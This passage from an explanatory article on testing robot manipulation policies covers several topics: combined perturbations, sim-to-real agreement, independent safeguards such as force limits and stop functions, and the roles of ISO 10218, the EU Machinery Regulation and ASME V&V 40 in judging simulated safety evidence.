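Suppose low sun, a displaced camera and a shiny object each affect one pick in 50. If they are independent, all three coincide once in 125,000 picks, or about once every four months at 1,000 picks a day. A benchmark that changes one factor at a time never tests that combination. The factors may also coincide more often, for example if a cleaner who works at dusk switches on different lights and bumps the camera.

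*When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) combines changes of viewpoint with a non-visual factor, the delay between the camera image and the robot's response. Tests of changed scenes normally set this delay to zero. With no delay, pi-0.5's success rate fell from 97% at the usual viewpoint to 57% at 60 degrees. The study also counts safety violations separately in successful and failed episodes, and it uses the same episodes for every combination of delay and viewpoint.

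#### Faults the camera can't see

A test that varies only lighting, textures and cameras would also miss faults that leave the robot's images looking normal. When Cui and colleagues added errors of 2 cm to the controller's estimate of where the arm was, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks fell from 96% to 47%. Running the controller at the wrong rate cut the success of another policy, Cosmos Policy, from 97% to 42%.

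#### People

Most of the benchmarks described so far have no people in the scene. *HABIT* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training robots to work near people, trained pi-0.5 on recordings with one person and one robot, then tested it with two people. The success rate was 65%, the same as with one person, and the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts between its movements and theirs. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which never occurred in the training data. The unchanged success rate does not reveal this weakness. With only 46 conflicts, the true collision rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

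#### Conditions chosen to cause failure

An average over random conditions is also a poor guide to the harm someone could cause on purpose. Suppose one table pattern in 10,000 makes the arm swing dangerously. A test with 500 random patterns has about a 5% chance of including one, but a person who discovers such a pattern can use it every time. Testing for deliberate attacks means searching for the worst case, under some assumption about what an attacker can change. *MANIGUARD* treats such attacks as a separate problem and uses only ordinary instructions in ordinary scenes, so the rule violations it reports occurred without an attacker.

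### The case for simulated safety tests, and the case against

The best argument for simulation is that some tests are too dangerous or expensive to run on a real robot. Researchers should not put a person's hand in a robot's path to find out how a new policy reacts. Real damage is also hard to undo, and there are too many hazardous situations to stage each one. A simulator can repeat the same spill a thousand times and record which movement tipped the glass.

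Simulation can find real hazards. In *MANIGUARD*, a version of GR00T N1.6 opened a drawer in simulation only after knocking over an object in front of it, and it did the same on a physical robot. A developer who saw the simulated result would have found the fault without breaking anything.

Robustness scores from simulation may be poor evidence of safety because the simulator may be wrong about the things that cause harm. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues that a policy can keep its success rate when it moves from simulation to hardware even though the safety assumptions behind it fail. For example, an arm might need 2 cm to stop for a person in simulation, where the motors respond instantly, but 5 cm on hardware. The real arm could still complete every task in an empty room.

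Force, for example, needs its own check. *Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of a policy, most of which used touch, in simulation and on a real robot. Success rates in the two settings correlated almost perfectly (Pearson *r* = 0.998). In both settings, the four policies with reported grip forces all gripped harder when told to hold an object firmly than when told to hold it gently, but the absolute forces differed between simulation and reality. A developer could use this simulator to check that "gently" produces less force than "firmly", but not to show that the grip stays below a limit in newtons.

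The near-zero correlation for safety violations in *MANIGUARD*, mentioned earlier, supports the same conclusion, but it doesn't prove that simulators can't predict violation rates. It covers only twelve combinations of policy, task and condition, with 30 episodes of each in simulation and on the robot. The simulated and real scenes matched only approximately. Software judged the simulated episodes while a person judged the real ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring.

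A hazard found in simulation is worth investigating even if the simulator is crude, because a few real trials can confirm or dismiss it. Finding no hazards in simulation is much weaker evidence about safety, because the simulator may lack the physics, people or measurements needed to reveal one.

### Which decisions can rest on simulated results

How much accuracy a simulator needs depends on the decision and on what happens if it is wrong.

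| Decision | What the simulation contributes | If the simulator is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for weaknesses | Failures to investigate | Wasted checks, or a missed weakness |
| Choosing hardware tests | A list of the most damaging changes | Robot time spent on the wrong conditions |
| Setting operating limits | Success at graded levels of change | A limit that is too loose or too strict |
| Rejecting a policy | Evidence of serious failure | The loss of a good policy |
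| Certifying a policy as safe | At most, supporting evidence | Injury or damage |

The evidence supports the first two uses well, particularly for camera changes, where simulated and hardware results agree most closely. They agree less on table textures, so the hardware tests should include textures whatever the simulator predicts.

Setting operating limits takes more care. A developer might conclude from a simulated test that a robot can keep working until the camera has moved 10 degrees. In the CamVLA hardware trials, pi-0 had already lost more than a third of its usual success at that point. The developer should therefore test the physical robot at the proposed limit and just inside it, then leave a margin. The workplace also needs a way to enforce the limit. For example, software could check the camera's view of a marker fixed to the table before each shift and block startup if the marker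 appears in the wrong place.

Rejecting a policy because of its simulated results is usually safe for people, but it can be a mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, OpenVLA almost always failed to close a drawer in SimplerEnv but usually succeeded on the real robot. If the simulated failures do not look dangerous, a few real trials before the final decision can prevent such a mistake.

Overestimating real performance matters more for safety because it can lead someone to approve a policy that fails in use. In the same comparison, the open reproduction of pi-0 did well in simulation at moving an eggplant to a basket but failed 86% of the time on the real robot. Even an accurate score would not have been enough to certify the robot, since it would not have covered forces, people or what the robot does after a fault.

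### Safeguards that don't depend on the policy

Most industrial machines are safe because other parts limit the damage when the main controller makes a mistake. A force limit stops or reverses the arm when it presses too hard. A stop function halts the arm when someone presses a button or steps through a light beam. A compliant gripper gives way on contact, so it needs no sensor.

Engineers call such a component safety-rated if its maker has shown that it works as reliably as required, including when one of its own parts fails. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests of the humanoid robot Pepper for use in a library. Pepper's camera detected obstacles in most cases, but it isn't safety-rated, so avoiding collisions by sight counts only as a convenience, and the bumper provides the protection. In another test, a park-cleaning robot's visual system detected a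 child standing up but missed the leg of a charcoal grill.

A safeguard adds little if it fails at the same time as the policy. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous movement in 0.1% of picks normally and in 5% when the camera is displaced, which is the case for 2% of picks. A monitor that watches the same camera misses 1% of dangerous movements normally and 50% when the camera is displaced. Multiplying the two average rates gives

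0.00198 × 0.0198 ≈ 0.00004,

or one undetected dangerous movement in about 25,000 picks. The correct calculation treats the two camera conditions separately:

0.98 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005,

or one in about 2,000. The naive estimate is 13 times too low because the displaced camera affects the policy and the monitor together. A force sensor in the wrist would not have this problem.

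Current image-based monitors are also unreliable in normal conditions. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested three models on recognising collisions and warning of imminent ones. The best result was 56% on a score that balances misses against false alarms.

Software that corrects the policy's commands does better, but still leaves a considerable risk of collision. In a difficult test in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter of this kind reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task success hardly changed, falling from 62.9% to 61.4%, and the share of episodes that were both successful and safe rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

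A learned safeguard can react well to unfamiliar images. *ShieldVLA* (2026) changed colours and lighting in simulated tests, mostly of mobile robots, and its method had the lowest safety cost in every condition. On one navigation task, safety improved under these changes. The paper's explanation is that the part of the system that estimates danger becomes more cautious when the images are unfamiliar. A safeguard should err towards caution, but another network, or the same one with a moved camera, might not.

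Independent safeguards have limits too. A force limit won't stop a gripper from dropping a knife or pouring hot water on someone. An emergency stop depends on a person reacting in time. Frequent stops may also tempt staff to raise the force limit to get the work done. If a robot stopped as often as Hughes' rigid gripper did on the raised table, it would make more sense to correct the table height or change the gripper.

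### What standards and the law ask for

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the space that people can enter. The standard starts with a hazard assessment and then requires safety functions such as the emergency stop to reach a stated level of reliability. Part 2 also covers how much force and pressure different areas of the human body can tolerate when people and robots share a space without a fence.

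A success rate under changed lighting meets none of these requirements. It can help with the hazard assessment, for example by showing that a moved camera makes the arm reach 10 cm too far. The designer would then have to show that the force limit also works at that distance.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that rely on machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A learned policy that only does the picking, while conventional circuits limit its force, probably falls outside that category. A learned monitor that decides when to stop the arm may fall within it, although it is debatable whether a network that no longer changes after training counts as self-evolving.

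The medical device field offers a useful example of how to judge a simulation's credibility. Under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard V&V 40, developers define the question that a simulation will help answer, then consider how much the decision depends on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. The greater the dependence and seriousness combined, the more evidence they need that the simulation is accurate for that use.

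Under this approach, a fairly rough simulator would be acceptable for deciding which 20 lighting conditions to test on a real robot arm. Using a simulator to set the arm's maximum speed near people would require measurements of real stopping distances and contact forces, taken with the same arm, gripper and load. SimplerEnv's published comparisons don't include stopping distances or contact forces.
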